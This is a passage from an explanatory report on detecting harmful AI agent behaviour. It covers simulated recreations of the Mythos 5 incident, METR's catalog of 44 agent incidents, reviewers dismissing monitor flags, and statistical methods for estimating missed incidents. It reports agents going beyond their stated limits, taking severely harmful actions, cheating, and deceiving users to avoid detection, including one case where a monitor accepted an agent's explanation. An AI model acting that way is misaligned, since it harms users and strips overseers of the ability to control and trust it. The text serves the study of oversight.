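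The incidents also provided material for new tests. Anthropic recreated parts of the Mythos 5 case in simulation, with a task that an agent could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Each time, the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the researchers are cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. Such tests provide new harmful traces for monitors, but the traces are variations on an incident that has already happened.

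New classifiers help only if people act on what they flag. By the spring of 2026, automated monitors at Anthropic were flagging flawed tasks used to train its models faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic found that in some cases reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In April the company stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from loopholes to broken instructions. The dismissals resemble the problem Axelsson warned about, in which staff learn to ignore frequent alarms, although these flags concerned tasks rather than agents' actions.

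### METR's collection of incidents

The cases so far come mostly from one company. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers a wider set of 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection.

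None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its trace. METR concludes that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied". The break-ins at Anthropic partly fit this view, because the agents did not try to hide what they had done and the traces were available for months.

However, METR's conclusion is a judgment about the evidence the agents left behind, and METR does not report a test in which a monitor caught all 44. A monitor can miss reckless behavior even when the evidence is complete. In the Mythos 5 case, which is not among the collection's listed sources, a monitor built to look for such behavior read the complete trace and still accepted the agent's explanation.

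The collection also reflects where METR could look:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models' abilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's published assessments of its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's publications, which may only mean that Anthropic publishes more. The 18 cases from METR's tests are the ones its staff found most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions. A language-model agent searched public documents for the rest of the public cases, and METR kept those with enough detail. This selection suits a catalog of what agents can do, but the catalog can't be used to estimate how often they do it.

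### Incidents that nobody has found

METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The missing incidents are the main problem for measuring detection, because recall depends on how many there are. With four discovered cases, recall would be 100% if there were no others and 10% if there were 36 more, but the list of discovered cases would be the same.

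Comparing two searches can sometimes give an estimate of how many are missing. Ecologists use this method to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second group and see how many in it already have marks. If the first search finds n₁ cases, the second finds n₂, and m cases appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Anthropic's July search found three break-ins, and the wider scan found four, including the same three. The estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean that the two searches together missed none.

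This estimate is valid only if a case missed by the first search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. Anthropic's two searches do not meet that condition. Both looked for agents that had reached the internet, so both would tend to miss harm that left no sign of internet access, and their agreement is not evidence that no such harm occurred. Anthropic also already knew about all four cases when it ran the second search.

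Reading a random sample of the traces that the filter rejected would avoid this problem if the readers could recognize harm, but it could still miss many harmful traces. The first stage of the wider scan rejected about 472 million traces. If reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was harmful. There could still be up to 472,000 harmful traces.
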